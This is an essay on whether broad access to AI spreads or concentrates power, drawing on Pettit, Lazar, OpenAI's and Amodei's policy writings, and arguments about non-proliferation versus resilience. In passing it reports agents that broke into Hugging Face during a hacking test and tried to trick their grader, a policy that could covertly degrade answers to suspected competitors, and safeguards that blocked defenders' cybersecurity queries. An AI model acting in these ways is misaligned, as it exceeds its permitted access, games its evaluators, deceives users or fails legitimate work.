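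So the optimistic case depends on AI assisting people more than it replaces them. Autor expected that it would, though he described this as a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast. By January 2026 he was saying that at least half of workers used AI in their jobs, across education groups and often without their employers' knowledge (Conversable Economist, *AI and jobs interview with David Autor*, 2026). It is less clear whether AI will go on assisting them. OpenAI wants to build an AI system that increasingly automates research, which is among the most expert kinds of work.

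### Page's bad scenario

Governments can buy cheap expertise too. In East Germany's last years, its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants watching about 16 million people, or roughly one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. In Page's bad scenario, a state assigns an AI agent to every citizen to look for early signs of disloyalty and either warn the person or report them.

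Access to AI could be equally wide in Page's good and bad scenarios. In the bad one, everyone might have an excellent assistant, but the state would read the conversations. The scenarios differ in whom the assistant works for. Page's good scenario therefore requires AI agents to serve the interests of the individuals who use them, and it requires market forces, transparency and competition to keep AI companies from slanting the content. Page concedes that current models already tend to give economically left-wing and culturally liberal answers to political questions, partly because of the text that developers train them on. If millions of people use the same few models to check what experts tell them, the suppliers of those models gain some of the influence that the experts lose.

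### Using AI, building on it and having a say in it

People who say that AI is becoming more democratic may mean that everyone can use it, that everyone can build on it, or that everyone has a say in it, and any of these can exist without the others. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to explain a lease is using AI. A programmer who turns a model into a lease-checking service for other shopkeepers is building on it. The programmer's business is more secure if anyone may download the model than if its owner can cut off access. People have a say when they help decide, for instance through an elected legislature, what models may do and who may sell them.

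The arguments about expertise mostly concern the use of AI. Marking the United States' 250th birthday in July 2026, Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who co-founded the online course provider Coursera, argued that America's great achievement is making scarce things abundant, and that AI is doing this for "powerful reasoning". In *Superagency*, Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato argue that AI will increase individual agency very broadly, and that the real danger is democracies leaving its development to less benevolent countries or groups.

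Etzioni's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy* reports both arguments alongside the pessimists', which are about who controls AI rather than who uses it. Control can be concentrated while use is widespread, as with Koller's dam, where a few owners control the turbines and anyone can plug into the grid. Similarly, anyone can use a leading model for $20 a month, but about half a dozen companies own the models and the data centres that train them.

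The table shows which of the three claims each author makes. Koller and Hoffman and Beato appear as Etzioni reports them.

| | Everyone can use it | Everyone can build on it | Everyone has a say in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor | Yes, given basic training | No claim | Yes, as a collective choice, with no set procedure |
| Koller | Yes | No claim | No claim |
| Hoffman and Beato | Yes | Only that democracies should develop AI | No claim |
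| Page | Yes | No claim | Indirectly, through competition and transparency |
| OpenAI | Yes, its main aim | Yes, but its strongest models are closed | Yes, with few details |

OpenAI is the only one to make all three claims, sometimes in a single phrase. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), its chief executive and chief scientist, want a future in which many people, companies and countries can "build, benefit, and hold power". Their practical goal is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company's record on letting others build is mixed. It released two open-weight models in 2025, but its most powerful ones remain closed, as Wheatley (2026) notes in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered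 in too few hands*.

Even the promise that everyone can use AI has limits. In a passage of its industrial policy proposals that appears in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI says that some systems may need controls for safety. It also says that taking part in the AI economy should depend on access to AI that is useful, affordable and private, not on access to the most powerful models. This is reasonable, but it promises less than the goal Altman set in the same month, "truly general AI" for as many people as possible.

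### The possibility that OpenAI's contrast leaves out

That goal comes from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April. It describes two possible futures, one in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". Altman prefers the second and promises to resist the consolidation of power.

The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions*, pointed out that Altman does not mention a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. Leaving it out allows OpenAI to promise decentralisation while remaining a central supplier. If one company ran a personal AGI for everyone, each person would gain "power to", but the company would have "power over" them all, because it could change what eight billion assistants recommend, what they refuse to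 do and what they cost. Altman also uses the goal of universal prosperity to defend OpenAI's huge purchases of compute and its expansion into more stages of the supply chain, both of which could make it harder for others to compete.

OpenAI has since adopted much of the missing position. Altman wrote in September 2026 that no single lab or country should accumulate outsized power, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, saying that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This answers The Decoder, at least as stated policy. But competition lets dissatisfied customers switch suppliers, which is less than having a say. It gives customers no influence over practices that all suppliers share, and it gives people who aren't customers no influence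 at all.

### How specific is OpenAI's promise of democratic decisions?

Altman's *Our principles* pairs wide access with a requirement that key decisions about AI be made through democratic processes and not by AI labs alone. It does not specify those decisions, who would take part in them or what would happen if the public disagreed with OpenAI.

In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to report on catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and face enforceable accountability. It wants Congress to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable models. It also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would leave fewer elected bodies able to decide how to handle those risks. Altman and Pachocki also propose an international organisation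 that could help slow frontier development when necessary.

These commitments count because legislation is a democratic process, but OpenAI's record on legislation is less encouraging. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* notes that the company lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports and created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. OpenAI now proposes similar measures. The same article acknowledges that the company may have objected mainly to a state, rather than the federal government, making the rules. The Decoder also questioned whether the promise of democratic decisions is consistent with the millions that AI labs spend on political campaigning.

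Outside legislation, OpenAI has so far been willing to experiment with public input. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* gathered the views of 1,000 Americans on the risks of AI, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings matched the company's Model Spec, its written rules for model behavior, about 80% of the time. Researchers turned some disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

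OpenAI published the data from this exercise, explained that changes to the highest-level rules were less likely to succeed, and acknowledged that it had not shown participants the final proposals. But it chose the questions and made the decisions, so in Bovens's terms the exercise was consultation rather than accountability.

OpenAI used a looser process for its industrial policy ideas. It invited people to refine them or choose among them "through the democratic process", and by June 2026 it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox, according to an update to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In a November post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate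 before passing each new threshold of capability. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, and did not say which institution should decide for society.

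## The view that access without control changes little

Autor, Page and OpenAI are hopeful mainly because of what people can do with AI systems that someone else owns. Other writers agree that these systems are useful but deny that using them gives people much power. The owner can change what a system does, what it costs and who may use it, so users keep their new abilities only as long as the owner lets them. This view is based on a theory of freedom that is much older than computers.

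### Freedom as non-domination

Roman writers contrasted the slave, who depended on a master's will, with the free person, who could make a standard range of choices whatever other people wanted. A slave with an easygoing master might spend the day much as a free citizen did, but only with the master's permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit has led the modern revival of this "republican" idea of freedom. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if it never does so. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

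Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets the worker talk freely at election time. The worker has latitude but not liberty, because the employer decides whether the latitude continues. In *Just freedom*, a Prospect interview, Pettit said that nobody can be free "under the thumb of another person", even a really nice one.

Dahl measures A's power over B by how much A's action changes what B does. Domination also depends on who decides whether A acts, and on what would stop A. The law can therefore reduce domination without making the stronger party poorer. If the law forbids an employer to fire people for their opinions, the employer still owns the company, but workers no longer need the employer's goodwill to say what they think.

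Pettit treats some cases of domination as more serious than others. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as communicating, managing their own affairs and entering contracts. People may not need protection against trivial penalties, and social pressure sometimes restrains the powerful well enough without a law.

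Niko Kolodny, echoing earlier work by Thomas Simpson, argues that Pettit's theory of freedom as the absence of domination implies that nobody is ever free, because some group of people could always combine to coerce any individual. Pettit replies that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. This distinction is useful for AI because a company that runs a model already has the power to change its rules, whereas an alliance of every AI company against one customer is only a possibility.

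Kolodny prefers to object to some people ranking as inferior to others. As Pettit reads him, the stronger party can end that wrong by refusing to use or welcome its power. On that reading, an AI supplier that showed such restraint would be fairly harmless, but Pettit would still consider it a mild kind of master.

### The supplier as doorkeeper

Hamilton (2025) applies this theory to AI in *Digital Domination*. He quotes an earlier formulation by Pettit, that freedom requires "not just that the doors be open but that there be no doorkeeper" who could close, jam or hide a door more or less without cost.

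An AI supplier can interfere in all the ways Pettit lists. Suppose the tenants' group in the invented landlord case drafts its answers with a commercial AI system. The supplier could stop the system from drafting court papers, raise the price from $20 a month to $200, set the system to present settling as the safest course, or threaten to close accounts that produce too many documents. It might have good reasons, such as fear of liability for bad legal advice, but the group has no say in the decision and nowhere to contest it. Suppliers have cut off some customers, but on the republican view the group's position would be insecure even if none ever had.

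Hamilton's examples are digital advertising and social media. A person shopping in secret for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices do not spoil the surprise. The shopper anticipates what the algorithm will do, much as a slave anticipates what a master will do, but the inconvenience is slight and hardly affects a basic liberty. Hamilton's political example is more serious. Platform companies can influence elections in countries that struggle to hold them to account, partly because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than states can respond.

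Whether AI suppliers threaten basic liberties depends on what people need AI for. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, and Pettit accepts that the list of basic liberties changes with technology. Someone who loses a chatbot account today can still write a letter or ring a lawyer. If courts, banks and employers expected everything to come through an AI agent, losing the account would be more like losing a bank account. The case that suppliers threaten basic liberties therefore gets stronger as AI gets more useful, so people who expect AI to transform what ordinary people can do have the most reason to ask who could take those abilities away.

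AI also affects people who never chose a supplier, such as loan applicants. Hamilton discusses a contrary argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think algorithms could reduce domination because software has no will of its own and leaves officials less discretion. But they add that customers must be able to challenge a bank's algorithm, or it may simply transmit the will of its creators. This condition matters because automating a loan officer's judgement moves the discretion to whoever sets the algorithm.

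### Lazar on the authority to govern users

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, and beliefs and desires. Search engines, social networks and chatbots give their operators all these forms of power, because much of what people see, say and buy passes through them. People can break a law, but the operator of an online system can make an act impossible, as Meta did when it stopped users' avatars from entering one another's personal space in its virtual world. An operator can also change the rules for billions of people at once, whereas a new law needs publicity and depends largely on people's willingness to obey.

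Lazar describes how AI companies "align" chatbots with human values in the same terms. In one method, a model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and another copy of the model ranks the answers against a list of written principles. Developers train the model on these rankings until it reliably gives the preferred kind of answer. Lazar thinks the real target of this method, which people usually call controlling the model, is the user, who loses the option of getting certain kinds of help. Because the principles overlap and conflict, the model does most of the interpreting, so Lazar concludes that it exercises power over users too.

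Lazar asks what this power is for, how its holders use it and whether they have the right to it. He does not want to abolish it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb uses this power to remove an option, and somebody has to stop the users of a shared system from preying on one another. A company can choose good ends by itself, but it cannot give itself authority on behalf of the people it governs. Lazar thinks Facebook's Oversight Board often makes reasonable decisions by impeccable procedures but still lacks authority, because Facebook created it unilaterally. The same objection applies to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* exercise.

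Lazar rejects non-domination as the basis for this argument. He thinks that nobody can eliminate every possibility of domination, that trying to would be undesirable, and that the ideal conflates several concerns. He relies instead on protection from the risk of wrongful interference, equal relations between people, and collective self-determination. This strengthens the case against unaccountable suppliers, because readers who reject Pettit's theory can still accept it. If a supplier were very unlikely to abuse its position, its users would largely have liberty in Lazar's sense, but they would still have no share in governing the system.

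### Who chooses what to build

Access to AI lets people choose among existing systems but not decide which systems are developed. A call-centre worker with a free chatbot, for example, has no say in whether developers build tools to help call-centre staff or to replace them. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people with power steer a technology's direction, and that the public benefits widely only when others can push back. In an essay for GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni quotes their judgement that AI's current course harms both the economy and democracy. According to Lin and Ganz's *AI and Practicing Democracy*, Acemoglu accepts that AI could support democratic practice but says that firms mostly use it to cut costs and raise productivity on particular tasks, which deepens existing inequalities.

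Emily Lin and Marshall Ganz, who teach community organising at Harvard, want people "not only to consume, not only to participate, but to govern". They point to the Writers Guild of America's contract negotiations, which protected writers from exploitation by the owners of AI and gave them practice in using power together. Danielle Allen, the political philosopher whose lab published their essay, makes a related argument in *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). She argues that justice requires people to share in making political decisions, and that fair treatment by those who decide is not enough. By that standard, giving everyone a free AI assistant would distribute a benefit without sharing power.

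Nasi (2026), in *When is AI democratic?*, proposes a test along these lines, under which AI is democratic when it helps to redistribute power and make relations between people more symmetrical. The test covers both how people make AI, including its design, economics and governance, and what AI does in fields such as education, healthcare and politics. An AI system can do well on one and badly on the other. An AI tutor that one company controls might narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils while giving the company power over their schools. A model that the public governs might still help the police to watch protesters. Anyone applying the test has to decide how much gain on one side makes up for a loss on the other.

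Involving the public in design is not enough on its own to redistribute power. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés criticise writers on participation for endorsing "citizen power" without analysing in depth the legal, economic and political arrangements that redistribution would require.

The journalist Garrison Lovely takes this objection furthest, arguing in Obsolete in November 2026 that the AI industry asks people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. One example is an exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help update the principles that guide Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic alone decides whether and how to use the answers, so Lovely considers the exercise little more than market research.

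Lovely was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might contribute to Claude's principles, but not yet, because legislation is too slow. In September, he told CBS that democratic governments might jointly oversee AI, which would take years to arrange. Yet he has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both timelines, companies will have decided whether to build such AI before the public has a say.

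Lovely's point about the order of decisions is hard to answer. Lovely also claims that no public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labour, but this is unsupported, and voters who expected cheaper medicine or shorter working hours might disagree. Legislatures can also ban a technology without a company's invitation, although their failure to do so is weak evidence of consent. Amodei worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. That is a good reason not to hand the technology to one state, but it does not address the demand for a vote on whether to build it.

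### When both sides buy the same system

AI suppliers can also profit from other people's conflicts without taking part in them. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (Schneier on Security, February 2026), describes arms races between users of AI. In an early version in 2017, broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments to the US Federal Communications Commission, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions on the other side. By one 2025 estimate, people were using AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. As submissions multiply, agencies turn to AI to read them. Schneier and Sanders expect any advantage for the people in the race to be temporary, while the suppliers keep profiting.

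The invented landlord case works the same way. Once both sides use AI, there are still ten claims for each answer, but the supplier's system now helps produce 550 papers a month. At an invented price of $2 a paper, the supplier earns $1,100 a month. If the court buys the system to clear its backlog, the supplier gains another customer.

A rival view is that AI amplifies everybody. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI’s Democracy Problem* (2026) gives the example of an election candidate who cannot afford advertisements or professional campaign materials. Which view is right depends on whether AI multiplies what people already have or adds a similar amount to each. Suppose an incumbent can produce 100 advertisements and a challenger five. If AI multiplies both totals by five, the incumbent still has 20 times as many. If it adds 50 to each, the incumbent has 150 to the challenger's 55,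 less than three times as many.

Etzioni reports Schneier's observation that AI mostly makes the powerful more powerful, which fits the view that AI multiplies existing power. But Schneier and Sanders argue that people who face AI can also use it to their own advantage, and that governments can resist the concentration of power with competition law, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI.

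### Can users discipline the owners?

Etzioni distinguishes controlling AI from using it, so the pessimists and the optimists can both be right. The printing press, for example, broke the Catholic Church's monopoly on scripture, and about four centuries later William Randolph Hearst used it to build a newspaper empire. Etzioni thinks the open question is whether control or access is spreading faster.

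The distinction between control and use is sound, but each affects the other. Owners might use their control to take back what users have gained, or users might restrain the owners because users are numerous and pay.

One reply to the republican argument is that most useful technologies belong to somebody else. Few people own a power station or a telephone network, yet hardly anyone feels enslaved by the electricity company. Republicans can answer that they object to unchecked discretion, not to ownership. An electricity company has little discretion where regulators set its tariffs and require it to serve everyone. It also has no influence over what a lawyer writes, whereas the company that supplies the lawyer's AI drafting software might. The comparison therefore supports regulating AI suppliers more than leaving them alone.

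Competition is a better reply. Taylor (2013) argues in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that competitive markets protect people from arbitrary power for the same reason the rule of law does. Where one company dominates the labour market, as the Anaconda Copper Mining Company did in Butte, Montana, workers with no alternative employer must put up with their managers' whims, including harassment and dangerous conditions, whereas workers who can easily find another job do not depend on any one employer's goodwill. By the same reasoning, a person who can move from one chatbot to an equally good one without losing anything by it is not at the mercy of either supplier.

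A supplier's power over a customer depends on how much it would cost the customer to leave. Suppose that a business pays $1,000 a month for an AI service, that rivals charge the same, and that moving would cost $6,000 in staff time. If the business plans two years ahead, its supplier can raise the price by up to $250 a month before switching would save money. If moving cost only $600, the limit would be $25. Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions has almost nothing to move. A company that has built its products around one model has much more, and a government department may be as stuck as the state in Tran's example that cannot leave its cloud provider.

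Taylor's argument also depends on conditions that the AI market may not meet. He notes that hospitals in the same city often agree on nurses' pay, which gives each hospital power over nurses even though they seem to have a choice of employers. About half a dozen companies own the leading AI models. Taylor thinks any degree of market power may create opportunities for domination, and that only the state can secure many of the conditions for effective competition. His view therefore supports the case for stronger competition law.

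He also quotes Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them. An AI supplier is in the same position. A hypothetical company with 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month takes in $1 billion a month. Losing one subscriber would cost it a fifty-millionth of that revenue, but losing 5% of them would cost it $50 million a month, which its directors would notice. Wide use can therefore discipline owners, but mainly when many users leave together or are likely to. The writers' contract suggests that organised groups can win terms that individuals cannot.

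Users cannot escape a restriction by switching suppliers if every supplier imposes it, although suppliers that adopted it independently would not dominate anyone as a group in Pettit's sense. The threat of users leaving also disciplines suppliers only if they need their customers' money. A company that earned more from using its best model itself than from selling access to it would have little reason to care if its users left.

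## The view that the strongest systems should be held by few, under checks

Pettit, Lazar and Lovely all object to a few companies controlling AI. Other writers think wide access to some capabilities would be worse, because a system that helps everybody also helps the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible. They would leave those capabilities with a few holders, at least until defences improve, and have outsiders supervise the holders closely. Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would be one of the holders, makes the fullest case for this view in four essays from 2026.

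Amodei wants developers to block particular uses, democracies to keep advanced chips away from autocracies, and outsiders to test the strongest models before release. He does not propose to stop ordinary people from using AI, and Anthropic sells access to Claude.

### Misuse by individuals

In January, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the two rarely occur in the same person. Somebody who can make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who would want one lack the training and patience. One exception was the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but even that group could not produce a contagious agent. An AI system that guided an average person through the work over weeks or months would give the ability to people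 who already have the motive.

Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. By January 2026, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. He thinks the best objection is that few people would try, because an attack could infect the attacker and most disturbed people would not keep at it for months, but he replies that it only has to happen once.

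An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how many people are able to carry out an attack. Suppose that each of them has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. If 5,000 experts have the ability, the chance of an attack that year is 0.05%. If 100 million people have it, the expected number of attacks is ten a year. Safeguards that stopped 99.9% of those would cut the chance of an attack to about 1%, which is still 20 times the risk from the experts alone. These estimates depend on the assumed rate of one in ten million, and nobody knows the real rate.

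Anthropic's main safeguard, besides training Claude to refuse, is a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. It adds close to 5% to the cost of running some models. A competitor could save money by removing its own classifier, so Amodei wants laws as well as voluntary measures. He worries less about AI-led cyberattacks, which already happen, because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

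### Misuse by governments and companies

Amodei worries more about large organisations seizing power than about individual attackers. In January he ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Like Ball and Hadshar, he worries that rulers may no longer need other people's cooperation. He would still give democracies AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

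His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that AI will soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use. He would also guarantee that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, has access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them, so access to just any chatbot would not be enough.

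Amodei is less specific about companies. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, will be inadequate, and that an AI company could use its products to manipulate millions of users. His example of a better structure is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Lazar's objection to Facebook's Oversight Board also applies to the trust, since Anthropic created it for itself.

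### Who would oversee the holders

Amodei's answer changed quickly during the year. In January he wanted transparency laws that make developers publish their safety tests, because stricter rules written too early might miss the real risks. He also called substantially slowing the technology untenable.

By June he thought transparency was no longer enough, largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. He proposed a system like the US Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan from the same month, under which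 the evaluator cannot block anything.

In September, Amodei called for slower progress after all in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI had begun doing much more of the work of building its successors. The other was an incident in July, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test, and then tried to trick the program grading them. Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside each leading company with employee-level access, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

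Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed writing them into law, together with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

### What Claude's constitution counts as legitimate power

Anthropic also tries to make Claude a check. Under the constitution it published in January, which sets out values it trains Claude to follow, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution gives three tests of legitimacy. The first is process, meaning whether people gain or use power by means widely recognised as fair, such as winning an election or making a better product, or by fraud, coercion or getting round constitutional limits. The second is accountability, meaning whether courts,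 elections or a free press can still check the power and others can later contest or undo it. The third is transparency, as opposed to concealment.

The accountability test is close to Bovens's idea of a forum that can impose consequences, though it also covers the ability to reverse what was done. The process and transparency tests concern how someone gains power over others. None of the tests covers access, capacity or agency. A company that openly built the best model, obeyed every court and kept the model to itself could pass all three without enabling anyone outside it to do anything new. The tests, which Anthropic wrote and can change, suit their purpose of helping a model recognise a power grab, but they can't show whether a legal and open concentration of power is good for the public.

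### The case as four premises

Put as an argument, the case for a few holders needs four premises:

1. The capability can cause mass harm.
2. Defence lags behind attack.
3. Outsiders can watch a small number of holders.
4. The watchers can be trusted.

The argument depends most on the premise that defence lags behind attack. If defenders gain as much from a dangerous tool as attackers do, spreading it may leave everyone safer. For biology the premise looks sound. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across large populations. Some simple defences are also missing. In an MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. For hacking the premise is much weaker, because a software company can use the same AI to find its own flaws and fix them for all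 its customers. Amodei makes the same distinction, so his argument supports withholding help with pathogens much more clearly than withholding a strong general model.

The first premise also has support outside Anthropic. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, argues that markets and lawsuits are often bad at preventing rare catastrophes, although he fears that panicking politicians will regulate too harshly. He reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, now seems to accept staged release for models like Mythos, in which a developer gives a new model to selected users before the public.

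Even a few holders are hard to monitor. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, where other countries could not detect them. A model is also a file that a thief can copy, and Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have worked far worse for software than for physical goods. Supervision therefore has to happen inside the companies. The Hugging Face incident began inside a leading company, which suggests that having few holders does not make them careful.

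### Can the watchers be trusted?

This premise has the least evidence behind it. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there, and that the money for a matching salary would come from the company's own backers. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop as its auditor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

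Karpf's objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but weaker against the June proposal, which would let the state stop a release. But a state with that power also needs oversight. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House has already asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos without specific legal authority. Amodei's proposal includes protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and these matter as much as the testing, because he ranks democracies that lead in AI second on his own list of dangers.

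The leading AI companies could benefit commercially from strict rules. The American Conservative argues that such rules would burden new companies most, and that the antitrust waiver Amodei wants for safety discussions would let the leading companies form a cartel. This does not refute the argument about pathogens, because a company can benefit from a rule that is also right, but it is a good reason for somebody other than the companies to write the rules.

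The risk also depends on how long the arrangement lasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five holders and each has a 1% chance a year of seriously abusing its position. The chance of at least one serious abuse is about 5% in a year and 40% over ten years. Concentration may therefore be the lesser risk over two years but the greater one over twenty. The June proposal lets a developer release each model once it passes its tests, but it would not increase the number of companies able to build such models.

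### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. But in July he argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the safety debate has focused on bad actors and neglected who gets to build AI and make decisions about it. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects that the company assumed it had the right to set such a policy.

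He does not want openness at any cost. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, in which universities, industry and public bodies would share large amounts of compute, top researchers and access to the strongest models. Scientists could then work on the most advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He cites the internet as a precedent, since its designers kept its basic protocols open when telephone and computing companies had strong incentives to close them.

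The commons would most strengthen the premise that the watchers can be trusted, because it would train experts who understand the strongest models but do not depend on their makers for a career. It does not address the danger of pathogens. Konwinski does not say which results or models the commons would keep from the public, and publishing everything would spread dangerous knowledge. Training a new frontier model also costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, though he hopes that scarcity would encourage new methods. If the commons relied on those companies for access to their best models, it would still need their permission.

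Amodei and Konwinski mostly have different capabilities in mind. Amodei's clearest case is knowledge of how to make a weapon, while Konwinski is thinking of the ability to do research and build new systems. A commons using a strong model that blocks help with pathogens could satisfy both. Their positions conflict over AI research itself. Amodei wants evaluators to test for automated research, among other risks, because it could speed up the others, but restricting it would also restrict the work competitors do to catch up. Konwinski's suspicion is most justified here, since the restriction would protect Anthropic's market share as well as the public.

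### Non-proliferation or resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the strategy more broadly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology whose effects will unfold over decades. They call limiting who holds dangerous AI "non-proliferation", a term from nuclear arms control. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that this policy is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, which fails if a model leaks or somebody else trains its equal. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society so that one failure does less damage.

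Four independent barriers that each fail three times in ten protect people better than a single barrier that fails one time in 20, because all four fail together less than 1% of the time. Keeping the single barrier as a fifth layer would protect people better still. Restriction therefore conflicts with resilience only where it deprives defenders of something they need.

Restricting what AI models will help with can hinder defenders against hacking. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, it could not use Claude, whose safeguards blocked broad questions about cybersecurity, according to The American Conservative. It instead used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's permission. Restricting information about pathogens hinders defenders much less. A hospital preparing for an epidemic needs air filters,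 rapid tests and vaccines, but hardly any of its staff need instructions for making a virus more contagious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions on principle. In Downes's summary, they argue that extraordinary interventions limit what people may do because of harms that have not yet happened, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government. The first objection is weaker when the harm is a pandemic that might kill millions, since waiting for it to happen would defeat the purpose of the restriction. The third is a fair criticism of the White House's request about Mythos, but not of a law that a legislature passes and courts can review.

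Advocates of resilience acknowledge that it needs action by many more people and organisations than a chokepoint does, and that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. If governments keep delaying, Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to end up with restrictions that are more onerous and less effective. The time available depends on how fast dangerous abilities arrive and spread. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI will spread slowly. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, defences that take a decade to build will come too late for the first dangerous systems, and restrictions would be needed until the defences are ready. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about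 the pace, there is time to build the defences, and the main danger is that restrictions meant to be temporary will stay in place after they are no longer needed.

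## Does access to AI change who can act?

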